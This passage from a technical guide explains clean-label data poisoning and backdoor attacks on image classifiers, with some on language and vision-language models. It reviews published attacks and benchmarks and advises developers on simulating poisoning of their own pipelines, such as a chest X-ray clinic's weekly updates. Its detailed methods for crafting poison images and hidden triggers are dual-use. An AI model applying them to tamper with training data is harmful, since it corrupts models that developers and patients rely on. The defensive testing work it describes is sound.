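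The attack succeeded in all 1,099 runs. The retrained network gave its wrong answers a median probability of 99.6%. Clean accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst, too little for a developer to notice. The poison image rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average.

The perfect score depends on the retrained layer having more weights than there are training images. InceptionV3 passes 2,048 features to that layer, giving it 2,048 weights to adjust, while the training set had only 1,801 images including the poison. With more unknowns than equations, some setting of the weights fits every training image exactly, provided that no image appears twice. Training was therefore certain to find a boundary that put the poison image in its labeled class. The target image had no such guarantee, but it landed in the same class because its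 features were so close to the poison image's. The researchers normally adjusted each poison image until the distance between their features was smaller than the smallest distance between any two training images.

Shafahi and colleagues note that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. A developer who retrains the last layer on a few hundred pictures has a classifier in much the same position as the dog-and-fish one, but a developer with 100,000 pictures and two classes can't assume the same result. Extra classes also add weights. When the researchers added a cat class with 900 images, the layer had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 images, and the attack succeeded on all 100 target images they tried.

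### Why one image fails when every layer retrains

The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small version of AlexNet, an older network design, and retrained all of its layers. A single poison image no longer worked. Its features matched those of the target image before retraining, but afterward they were back among those of its own class, while the target image's features remained among those of the target's class.

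When the early layers are frozen, the network can fit the poison image only by moving the decision boundary in its last layer. When those layers can change, it can compute different features for the image instead. The poison image exploits small flaws in the early filters that make a picture of a frog produce the features of an airplane. Because the image is correctly labeled "frog", training on it pushes the network to correct those flaws. Shafahi and colleagues confirmed that the decision boundary hardly moved when the early layers were also trained.

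### Fifty images with an overlay

To make the poison harder to remove by retraining, Poison Frogs blended the target image into each ordinary image at low opacity before running the feature-collision search. The poison images then contain some real content from the target image, which retraining can't remove as easily as it can correct a flaw in a filter. The attack also used many poison images, each made from a different ordinary picture. To keep the target image out of the target class, the network would have to learn features that separate it from all of them. In the successful attacks it did not, and the target image moved into the target class along with the poison images.

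In one experiment, the target image was a bird, and the poison images were dogs with the bird blended in at 30% opacity. In another, the target was an airplane, and the poison images were frogs with the airplane blended in at 30% or 20%. The researchers varied the number of poison images from 1 to 70 and ran 30 trials at each setting. The attack succeeded more often with more poison images and less often with the fainter overlay. With 50 poison images, about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the classifier labeled the bird a dog in about 60% of trials.

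With only 30 trials, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The small sample also weakens the evidence that unusual target images are easier to attack. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. Chance could explain a gap of that size in so few trials, although much larger experiments have since found the same pattern.

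Two features of the set-up probably helped the attacker. The network was only 74.5% accurate on clean test images, so many pictures were already close to a decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues also trained it fully on clean data before retraining it for ten passes with the poison added, as a developer might when updating an existing model. The attack does much worse when the developer trains each new model from random weights.

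Poison Frogs also tested the attack without the overlay, without the variety of ordinary images, and without the feature-collision search, and the attack failed each time. This test used a single target image, an airplane to which the network gave a probability of only about 70%, so it doesn't establish that a plain overlay never works.

Whether the attack still counts as clean-label depends on the overlay's opacity. The researchers judged that a 30% overlay was often hard to recognize on CIFAR-10's tiny images, but that a 50% overlay was noticeable. The airplane overlays also left more visible traces on frogs than the bird overlays did on dogs. An overlay may be easier or harder to see on large photographs, so a developer has to check her own images.

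### Varying the opacity in ART

ART implements the attack in its FeatureCollisionAttack class. The developer supplies a trained network, the target image, the name of the layer whose features should match, and some ordinary images from the target class. The watermark setting, which controls the overlay's opacity, is off by default, so a developer who runs the class unchanged tests feature collision alone, the version that failed when the whole network was retrained.

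The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also has a default limit of 120 search steps, according to its documentation, while Shafahi and colleagues used 1,000 for the dogs and fish and 12,000 in their CIFAR-10 example with one poison image. The documentation describes similarity_coeff as a maximum number of iterations, apparently by mistake, since that setting corresponds to β. It also doesn't specify whether ART blends in the overlay before the search, as the paper did, or afterward. The developer can find out from the code, but she should look at the finished images in any case.

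In the mushroom example, she could choose 30 test photographs of the poisonous species as target images. For each one, she would make 50 poison images from photographs of the edible species, then run the test with no overlay and with overlays at 10, 20 and 30% opacity. That requires 120 retrainings, plus a few control models. She should drop any target image that the control models already classify as edible.

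The lowest opacity at which the attack works helps identify the cause. If it works with no overlay, the network's existing features are enough for the attacker, and the frozen layers are the likely reason. She could then unfreeze more layers and repeat the test, though training would take longer. If the attack works only with a fairly strong overlay, it depends on visible content from the target image, and human review becomes a more plausible safeguard. She can test that safeguard by mixing the poison images with clean ones and asking her usual reviewers to check the batch without telling them what to look for. An attack that works at an opacity most reviewers notice matters less than one that works at an opacity they miss, provided that someone reviews incoming images.

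If the attack fails at every opacity, she should first compare the original network's features for the poison images with those for the target image. If they are still far apart, the search stopped too early and she has learned nothing about the training. Even if they are close and none of 30 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be around 10%.

### Later clean-label methods

Feature collision works poorly when the attacker doesn't know the exact network, because features that coincide in one network can be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore surrounds the target image with several poison images in feature space. The target only has to fall somewhere inside the shape they form, because the last layer draws flat boundaries, so if it puts all the poison images in one class, it also puts every point inside the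 shape in that class.

In practice, the target image's features often ended up near the edge, where a small difference between networks could put them outside. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) moved them to the center by requiring the average of the poison images' features to match them. They tested this on networks that a developer had retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images with some layers frozen. Averaged over eight networks, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poison images, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. The attacker had made the poison images using substitute networks trained on the same data as the developer's original network. When the substitutes shared no training images with it, the success rate dropped to 20–25%.

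*Bullseye Polytope* also addresses a practical weakness of Poison Frogs, which targets one exact picture that a camera would hardly ever produce again. Aghakhani and colleagues made five poison images from five views of the same car. The attack succeeded on about half of the views they had not used, over 16 percentage points more than when they started from a single view. A developer worried about a particular object, rather than a particular file, should test with several views of it. ART's version of the attack accepts several target images and averages them.

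Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made the attack work on networks trained from random weights. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and that direction is called the gradient. An attacker who could add the target image with a false label would get a gradient that pushes the network toward his chosen answer. *Witches' Brew* instead makes small changes to correctly labeled images until their combined gradient points the same way. The attack minimizes

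B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient that the falsely labeled target image would produce and g_p is the combined gradient of the poison images. B is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. The gradients cover the weights in every layer, whereas feature collision looks only at the output of one layer, which retraining can change.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a common modern network. When Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into the same procedure, it succeeded 1.25% of the time. That comparison did not include the overlay, which at 30% can change a pixel by more than 70 brightness levels out of 255. Their procedure limited changes to 16. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of them gave an 80% success rate against ResNet-18.

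Data augmentation gave little protection against an attack designed to account for it. The CIFAR-10 attack succeeded every time without augmentation and 32.5% of the time with it, but the rate rose to 91.25% when the attack took the random crops and flips into account. A developer who simulates an attack that ignores her augmentation could therefore wrongly conclude that augmentation protects her classifier.

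The methods so far affect only target images chosen in advance. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2021) applied gradient matching to a backdoor, so that a colorful patch makes the model misclassify any image from the source class. The patch never appears in the training images. The poisoned images contain only small changes whose combined gradient imitates that of patched images with false labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the success rate was about 25% with 50 poisoned images, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. Even with 500, clean accuracy was only 0.15 points below the control model's. Searching the training set for a repeated mark can't find this attack, but a tester who knows the patch can still detect it by adding the patch to test images.

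*Sleeper Agent* lets the attacker choose any patch, whereas *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computes the trigger. A network is unlikely to learn an arbitrary mark stamped on target-class images, because it can already predict the label from the rest of the image. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, such a mark worked only when it was on about 70% of the target class. The *Narcissus* trigger is a pattern that strengthens whatever the network already associates with the target class. To compute it, the attacker needs examples of that class and some loosely related public images, but nothing from the other classes.

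Zeng and colleagues tested the trigger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They poisoned 0.05% of the images, which is 50 images, or 10% of the target class. The model then assigned 85.81% of test images with the trigger to that class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks using the same number of poisoned images. *Narcissus* also resisted several of the defenses that Zeng and colleagues tried. Resistance to an ordinary stamp on correctly labeled images is therefore weak evidence that a developer's pipeline would resist an optimized trigger.

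By 2026, researchers were also studying clean-label backdoors in vision-language models, which produce text from images. *CBV* (2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned data set in a public repository and knows nothing about the models later trained on it. *HalluProbe* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in such models, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with changed labels but harder to notice, partly because checks for wrong labels are less effective against them.

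### Easy and hard target images

An average success rate can hide large differences between target images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10. They used each of the other nine classes as the target class and trained eight networks for every combination of picture and target class. The average success rate was about 79%, but the attack worked on all eight networks in 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

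They found that a developer can often predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack. She trains several models on clean data and records, after every pass through the data, whether each one classifies the image correctly. With M models and N passes, the score is

EPA = (1/MN) Σ Σ 1{f_m,n(x_t) = y_t}

where x_t is the target image, y_t is its true class, and the term in braces counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy, but it is simply the share of correct answers over the whole of training. Images with a low score are near a boundary and take less poison to push across it. Xu and colleagues compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images under three attacks, each with a poisoning budget of 1%:

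| Attack and training | Success on high-scoring images | Success on low-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, frozen layers | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| *Bullseye Polytope*, frozen layers | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| *Witches' Brew*, trained from random weights, airplanes only | 47.3% | 93.8% |

Feature collision scored far below its perfect result on dogs and fish, although the network's early layers were frozen in both tests. Xu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 2,500 pictures in ten classes. With the standard 512 features, that layer has 5,120 weights, so this test also had more weights than images. Counting weights is therefore not enough to predict whether the attack will work. The tiny pictures, the different network and the stricter limit on visible changes may all have mattered.

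Some low-scoring images need little or no poisoning to be misclassified. In the tests with random starting weights, Xu and colleagues found that the clean model already assigned the image to the target class in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and target class. They removed these before comparing target classes. The score also did not reliably predict attack success on Tiny-ImageNet, perhaps because 500 images per class were too few for stable training.

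A developer who already trains several control models can calculate the score with little extra computation by saving the models' predictions after each training pass. She can then choose target images from both ends of the range and report the two groups separately. Xu and colleagues recommend using high-scoring images to judge how strong an attack is and low-scoring images to decide which images need protection. The difference matters most when only a small share of the training set is poisoned. When the target images were dogs, poisoning 1% of the training set worked on nearly all of them, but at 0.1% the attack succeeded on 26% of high-scoring dogs and 66% of low-scoring ones.

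## How much the test set-up changes the result: the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues

Feature collision succeeded every time when Shafahi and colleagues tried it on images of dogs and fish, but far less often when Xu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (final version 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues investigated how much the data, network and training settings can change such results. They re-ran four well-known attacks in a single framework, then changed the conditions, mostly one at a time.

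All four attacks are clean-label. Feature collision and convex polytope each aim at one target image, which convex polytope surrounds with poison images in feature space. The other two attacks create backdoors triggered by a small patch. The clean-label backdoor attack distorts images of the target class to make them hard to classify, then stamps the patch on them. The hidden-trigger attack uses ordinary-looking images of the target class whose features match those of patched source-class images, so the patch never appears in training.

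For each trial, the researchers randomly picked one of ten trained networks of the same design, a target image, a target class and the images to poison. They ran 100 trials per experiment. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope had used 30 and 50, always with the same pretrained networks, and the hidden-trigger paper reported only ten on CIFAR-10. The first round copied each paper's own conditions as closely as possible:

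| Attack | Network and training | Poison images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Small AlexNet, all layers retrained | 50 of about 50,000 | 92% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 5 of 500 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Narrow ResNet, trained from random weights | 500 of about 50,000 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Modified AlexNet, last layer retrained | 800 of about 50,000 | 69% |

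Even a careful replication of an attack can give a different result. The bird-to-dog attack by Shafahi and colleagues succeeded about 60% of the time. The benchmark used the same number of poison images and the same overlay opacity, but it chose pairs of classes at random and retrained for 20 passes instead of ten.

### What single changes did

The next table gives success rates in percent after each change to those baselines.

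| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training with augmentation | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the network under attack | 4 | 88 (as before) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 of 255 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
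| Network the attacker had not seen | 4 | 16 | 86 (as before) | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

"Standard training" here means data augmentation, normalization (rescaling pixel values to a common range) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most common rule for adjusting the weights of image networks. The paper reports inconsistent figures for the convex polytope attack under these conditions, 19% in the text and 12% in the detailed results.

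Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to both SGD and augmentation. Their detailed results support this for convex polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with augmentation, normalization and its original optimizer, Adam, and less often with SGD. The results don't support blaming SGD for feature collision's decline, since its success rate had already dropped to 42% with Adam and was 51% with SGD. Standard training also raised test accuracy from 74% to 86% for the small AlexNet and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. A developer who saves time by simulating attacks on a quickly trained, less accurate model is therefore likely to overestimate how often these attacks succeed. But *Witches' Brew* regained most of the success it had lost to augmentation when Geiping and colleagues simulated the crops and flips, so the low figures may not hold against an attacker who does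 the same.

Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network the attacker had not seen. The attacker's ignorance may not be the main reason feature collision did poorly, because the unseen network was a ResNet-18 and the attack also scored 4% in the experiment that simply switched to ResNet-18. The hidden-trigger attack scored 18% in that experiment and 2% when the attacker had prepared the images on a different network design, so both the network and the attacker's knowledge seem to matter. The clean-label backdoor attack still reached 86%, although it had used a different network for preparation from the start.

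More recent results suggest that the success of simple stamps depends much less on the network. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained three networks on it. The BadNets stamp and the optimized *Narcissus* trigger succeeded 100% of the time on all three. BppAttack, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of color levels in a picture, succeeded 99.8% of the time on ResNet-18, 59.5% on VGG-16 and 3.5% on ViT-Small, a vision transformer. The transformer was also a much weaker classifier, with 81% clean accuracy against 95% for ResNet-18, so its design may not be the only reason BppAttack rarely worked on it.

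The limit on pixel changes mattered because some of the "clean" images were visibly damaged. Feature collision originally had no hard limit, and it made one of the benchmark's cat images unrecognizable. A limit of eight brightness levels also rules out a 30% overlay. The hidden-trigger result in that row is hard to interpret because the paper gives the attack's baseline limit as 16 levels in one place and 8 in another.

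Three of the attacks came from papers on transfer learning, but the tests in those papers retrained networks on data that overlapped with the pretraining data. When the benchmark used networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of these attacks became much weaker, while convex polytope succeeded every time. Using a network pretrained on different data therefore does not by itself protect against poisoning.

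Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image as a rough substitute for photographing the same object again. With the flipped image, feature collision worked in 7% of trials. This result supports preparing such attacks from several views of an object, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with cars.

Larger patches worked better. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a patch three pixels wide, 33% with five and 69% with eight. The clean-label backdoor attack succeeded 86%, 97% and 100% of the time at the same sizes. The pattern on the patch could matter even more. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when the researchers replaced its patch with the hidden-trigger attack's, shrunk to the same three-by-three size.

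### The same 1% on data sets of different sizes

Researchers usually state the poisoning budget as a percentage of the training set. To see whether that is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set from 500 images to 50,000, with about 50 trials per size for three attacks and 100 for the hidden-trigger attack. Some of the results, in percent:

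| Poison images / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

With 500 training images, convex polytope looks like the most dangerous attack and the clean-label backdoor looks harmless. With 50,000, the order reverses, although the attacker controls 1% of the data in both cases. Convex polytope may become less effective because it attacks only the last layer, whose roughly 5,000 weights are enough to fit 500 images exactly but not 50,000. The clean-label backdoor requires a new network to learn to associate the patch with a class, and it hardly worked with fewer than 300 examples.

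A poisoning budget stated only as "1%" therefore omits the size of the training set, which can change the result from almost certain failure to almost certain success. A budget stated only as "500 images" is just as incomplete, because the convex polytope attack became weaker as the number of poison images rose along with the clean data.

Later experiments have tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more, and the clearest are on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size tested, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on one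 language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

Evidence from vision is less direct. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned the training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When the poisoned share was fixed, attacks succeeded more often on larger data sets and then leveled off, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples was decisive. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet and also found that success rose steeply, then leveled off, as the share increased. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), an attack on CIFAR-10 had already leveled off, with success near 100% at every share from 0.1% to 1%. The last two experiments can't separate the effect of number from that of share, since both rise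 together when only the amount of poison changes.

Results from Tajalli and colleagues count against a simple rule based on the number of poisoned images. When they poisoned 0.3% of each of several data sets with the BadNets stamp, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, but 94% on Tiny-ImageNet with 300. The data sets also differ in picture size and number of classes, and each figure comes from one training run. Poisoning a larger share did not always help the attacker. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones inside the network, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 0.3% of the images were poisoned, but only 30.1% when 5% were. On CIFAR-100, its success rate rose from 3.0% to 66.7% between the same two shares.

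Theory leaves room for both number and share. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier if its strength r satisfies

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training examples, R is the maximum size of a clean example, C sets how much weight training gives to fitting the data, and τ limits how closely clean examples may line up with the poisoned one. For large n, the required strength grows roughly as nτR. One poisoned example can be enough for a data set of any size, but it has to be stronger in a larger one. An image file limits how bright a pixel can be, so an attacker who reaches that limit may need more images. Peinemann and colleagues found that poison much weaker than the formula requires worked on real data,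 including CIFAR-10.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) supports measuring poison as a share of the training set. Its conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Doubling the training set would therefore double the number of poisoned images that the best possible defense could withstand. Ordinary training is not the best possible defense, so the conjecture is compatible with experiments in which extra clean data gave no protection.

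None of these studies separately varies the number of poisoned images and their share of the training set in an ordinary image classifier, but a developer can do so with her own data. She could train with 50 poisoned images in 10,000, 50 in 50,000, and 250 in 50,000, repeating each several times. If the first two give similar attack success rates, collecting more clean images will not protect her. If the second rate is much lower and the third matches the first, success depends on the share. She should keep the number of training passes the same and check accuracy on clean images, since the model trained on 10,000 images will probably be less accurate overall.

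### The standardized benchmark

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* sets common conditions to compare attacks fairly. No pixel of a poison image may change by more than 8 of 255 levels, backdoor triggers are five-by-five patches, and every attack uses the same random choices of images. Training uses SGD, normalization and augmentation.

In the transfer-learning tests, the network's layers are frozen except for the last. The CIFAR-10 version allows 25 poison images in 2,500, and the TinyImageNet version 250 in 50,000. The tests that train from random weights allow 500 in 50,000 and 250 in 100,000. The researchers also added two newer attacks, *Bullseye Polytope* and *Witches' Brew*. Success rates in percent:

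| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, random weights | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |
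| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain because they are reported inconsistently. The paper's appendix has lower figures for several CIFAR-10 transfer tests, such as 16% for feature collision on the known network. The project page lists 32% for feature collision on unseen TinyImageNet networks, where the paper has 2% in two places.

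The older attacks do poorly almost everywhere except against a frozen network the attacker knows. *Bullseye Polytope* almost always succeeds there, but no attack exceeds 10.5% on a frozen network the attacker hasn't seen. When training starts from random weights on CIFAR-10, only *Witches' Brew* works often. Its success rate averages 26% across ResNet-18 (45%), the architecture the attacker had access to, MobileNetV2 (25%) and VGG11 (8%).

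The same attack code can give different results when the test set-up changes. The airplane tests by Xu and colleagues used this benchmark's version of *Witches' Brew* on ResNet-18 with the same 1% budget, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 45% in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues attacked a single class and trained for 40 passes instead of 200.

The budget of 25 poison images also limits some attacks. With the training set still at 2,500 images, feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 59% with 100 poison images and to 93% with 250, which is every image in the target class. An attacker who prepared 250 images on several networks reached 69% on unseen networks, compared with 17% for one who used a single network. The two backdoor attacks stayed at 10% or below at every budget.

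### Counting retrained models

Even if a developer tests many marked images on one model, another training run may give a different result. Tajalli and colleagues measured this variation by training on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per attack. Success rates for three attacks varied by less than half a percentage point, but those for WaNet, which slightly warps the picture as its trigger, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The margin of error for the lowest run, calculated from about 9,000 test images, would be only one percentage point either way. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defenses, therefore recommends repeating runs and reporting both the average and the spread.

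The sample size is therefore the number of independently retrained models. If an attack on a single target image succeeds in a share p of n trials, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 92% success rate is 2.7 percentage points with 100 trials and about 5 with 30. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. This approximation fails near 0% or 100%. With 30 trials, for example, it puts the upper limit for a 92% success rate at about 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 79% to 98% for 28 successes in 30 trials.

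Comparing two rates takes more trials than measuring one, because both are uncertain. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For feature collision at 92% and convex polytope at 88%, it is 4.2 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues also write that success depends strongly on the pair of classes. On the pairs from the original papers, feature collision scored 80% and convex polytope 83%, which is 12 and 5 points below their rates on random pairs. The 5-point difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 50% and 60%, a developer would need nearly 400 trials of each.

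If an attack never succeeds, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. It is better to find the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. With a true rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. After 100 failures, this 95% upper limit is 3%. Three attacks in the benchmark scored 0% when training from random weights on TinyImageNet, but with only 25 trials each, their true rates could be as high as 11%.

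These formulas assume independent trials. Retraining 100 times against one target image measures only that image's vulnerability, which may be unusual. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, success against airplanes averaged 57% for the hardest target class, with a standard deviation of 42 points between images. A developer who can run 100 retrainings will learn more about her classifier as a whole by retraining once for each of 100 randomly chosen target images than ten times for each of ten images. If she tries 20 trigger patterns on a few models each, the best result will partly reflect luck, so she should repeat that test with new seeds before reporting the result.

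### Do published attacks overstate the danger?

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods pose no practical threat, though some of the newer ones should worry practitioners. Their experiments support this for the clean-label attacks they tested, under the limits they chose. They did not test changed-label attacks, so the low figures don't measure what an attacker who can relabel stamped images could achieve. They also chose to limit pixel changes, a limit that an attacker can ignore when poisoning a scraped collection that nobody looks at. They acknowledge that avoiding automated detection may often matter more than looking natural.

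A weak simulation can easily miss a real vulnerability. In the same experiments, the wrong patch, a small budget or preparation on a single network was enough to make an effective attack look harmless. Similarly, in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, the image triggers that did poorly at a 1% poisoning rate all achieved high success rates at about 5%.

A developer can guard against both errors by keeping her own training exactly as it is in production and giving the simulated attacker every advantage her threat assumptions allow, including full knowledge of the network, several trigger patterns and the largest plausible budget. If that attack succeeds, she can weaken it step by step to learn which advantage it depends on. If she starts with a weak attack and it fails, she can't tell whether her pipeline resisted it or the attack would have failed anywhere.

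## Tests on an application's own images: chest X-rays and steel inspection

Most of the success rates so far come from standard collections such as CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. A hospital or a steel mill has different images and fewer classes, and it often keeps updating its model. Any of these differences can change how well an attack works. Several researchers have therefore simulated poisoning on medical and industrial images.

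### A clinic that updates its model every week

The small open-source package attackai simulates the poisoning of a chest X-ray classifier. *ATTACK AI MODEL SIMULATION*, by the package's author, Deniz Dahman, describes an imaginary clinic whose model labels each X-ray "normal" or "pneumonia" before a lung specialist confirms the result. Every week the clinic sorts its new X-rays into one folder per class and trains the existing model further on them. An attacker who can reach those folders doesn't need access to the original training data to poison the model.

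The package offers two attacks on the new images. One corrupts them by an amount the user sets and can also add a stamp. The other swaps the contents of the two folders, so that every normal X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" and vice versa.

The results are in the documentation of a companion package, protectai. In *PROTECT AI MODEL SIMULATION*, Dahman reports that the original model classified 100% of normal X-rays and almost 100% of pneumonia X-rays correctly. After one poisoned update, it still recognized the normal X-rays but misclassified almost all the pneumonia X-rays. He doesn't state which attack caused this.

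The network classified nearly every X-ray as normal, whereas one that had fully learned the swapped labels would have failed on both classes. The cause may be that the new batch was unbalanced or that the update changed the weights too much. A control update with the same number of clean X-rays would show how much of the damage came from the poison. The result for normal X-rays also needs checking, because Dahman illustrates it with the same screenshot before and after the attack.

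The simulation, as documented, tests whether someone can ruin a model's accuracy through its update channel. That is a serious risk for a clinic that puts each new version straight into use, but the loss of accuracy is easy to catch. The clinic can score every update on a trusted test set, one class at a time, and go back to last week's model if the score for either class drops sharply.

A backdoor would pass that check, and the documented simulation doesn't test for one. It doesn't include stamping test images to see whether the stamp produces a chosen answer, and it reports no control update or repeated trials. The stamp option doesn't add a backdoor test, because the first attack alters images without moving them to the other folder. If both folders contain stamped X-rays in the same proportion, the stamp doesn't help the network predict either label.

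### Adding the missing comparisons

Suppose a weekly batch has 400 X-rays, 100 of them showing pneumonia, and the developer fears that someone could make pneumonia pass as normal. She can make four copies of the current model and update each with a different version of the batch:

| Update | Change to the batch | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | The effect of the update itself |
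| Labels only | 20 pneumonia images relabeled "normal" | Damage from false labels |
| Stamp only | 20 normal images stamped, labels correct | A simple clean-label attack |
| Stamp and labels | 20 pneumonia images stamped and relabeled "normal" | A changed-label backdoor |

The stamp-only version uses normal X-rays because a stamp on correctly labeled pneumonia images would, if anything, teach the model to link the stamp to pneumonia. After each update, she tests the model on unmarked images of both classes and on stamped pneumonia images absent from its training data. If the model classifies most of the stamped images as normal only after training on the last version, it has learned a backdoor that depends on false labels. She should repeat the comparison with several random seeds and several weeks' batches.

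The labels-only version matters because the same number of false labels can lower accuracy by very different amounts with and without a stamp. In the Fashion-MNIST tests by Khan and Abusaqer, random false labels on 5% of the training images lowered one simple classifier's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, while stamping and relabeling 5% lowered it by only 0.5 points. A likely reason is that the stamp let the classifier fit the false labels without changing how it classified unstamped images. The comparison isn't exact, because the random attack spread its false labels over many classes.

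With weekly updates, the poisoned share of the training data depends on which images the clinic trains on. Twenty poisoned images are 5% of the data if it trains only on the new batch of 400, but 0.2% if it also retrains on, say, 10,000 older X-rays. The developer should simulate the procedure the clinic uses and report the poisoned share of both the new batch and the full training data.

She should also simulate a series of updates. Later clean updates may weaken a backdoor, so she can apply several clean batches after the poisoned one and measure the attack success rate after each. An attacker could also add a few images a week instead of 20 at once. Dahman warns that slow poisoning could go unnoticed for some time, and Lee (2025) addresses the same threat in *Gradual poisoning of a chest x-ray convolutional neural network*.

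Protectai checks each batch of new images before the update. It compares them with stored measurements for each class and looks for swapped labels using an earlier model that the clinic trusts. *The Norm Culture* (2024), Dahman's preprint on the method, reports that it identified images altered by either attack.

A trusted model can also help detect the stamp-and-labels attack. If the model is 95% accurate, its predictions should differ from most of the 20 false labels and about 19 of the other 380, and a specialist could review all of those in one sitting. This check would probably miss the stamp-only batch, because its labels are correct. It can also fail if an earlier poisoned batch got through, because the "trusted" model may then have the backdoor itself and predict the false labels on stamped images. The clinic should therefore run the check with a model saved before the weekly updates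 began.

### Backdoors in chest X-ray models

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, tested whether a stamp can trigger a chosen diagnosis. They used a US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The dataset labels 14 diseases, and an X-ray can show several at once, so the network gives a separate probability for each. They stamped a tiny black square on 40% of the training images, labeled one chosen disease as present in those images and all others as absent, and trained the network with four random seeds.

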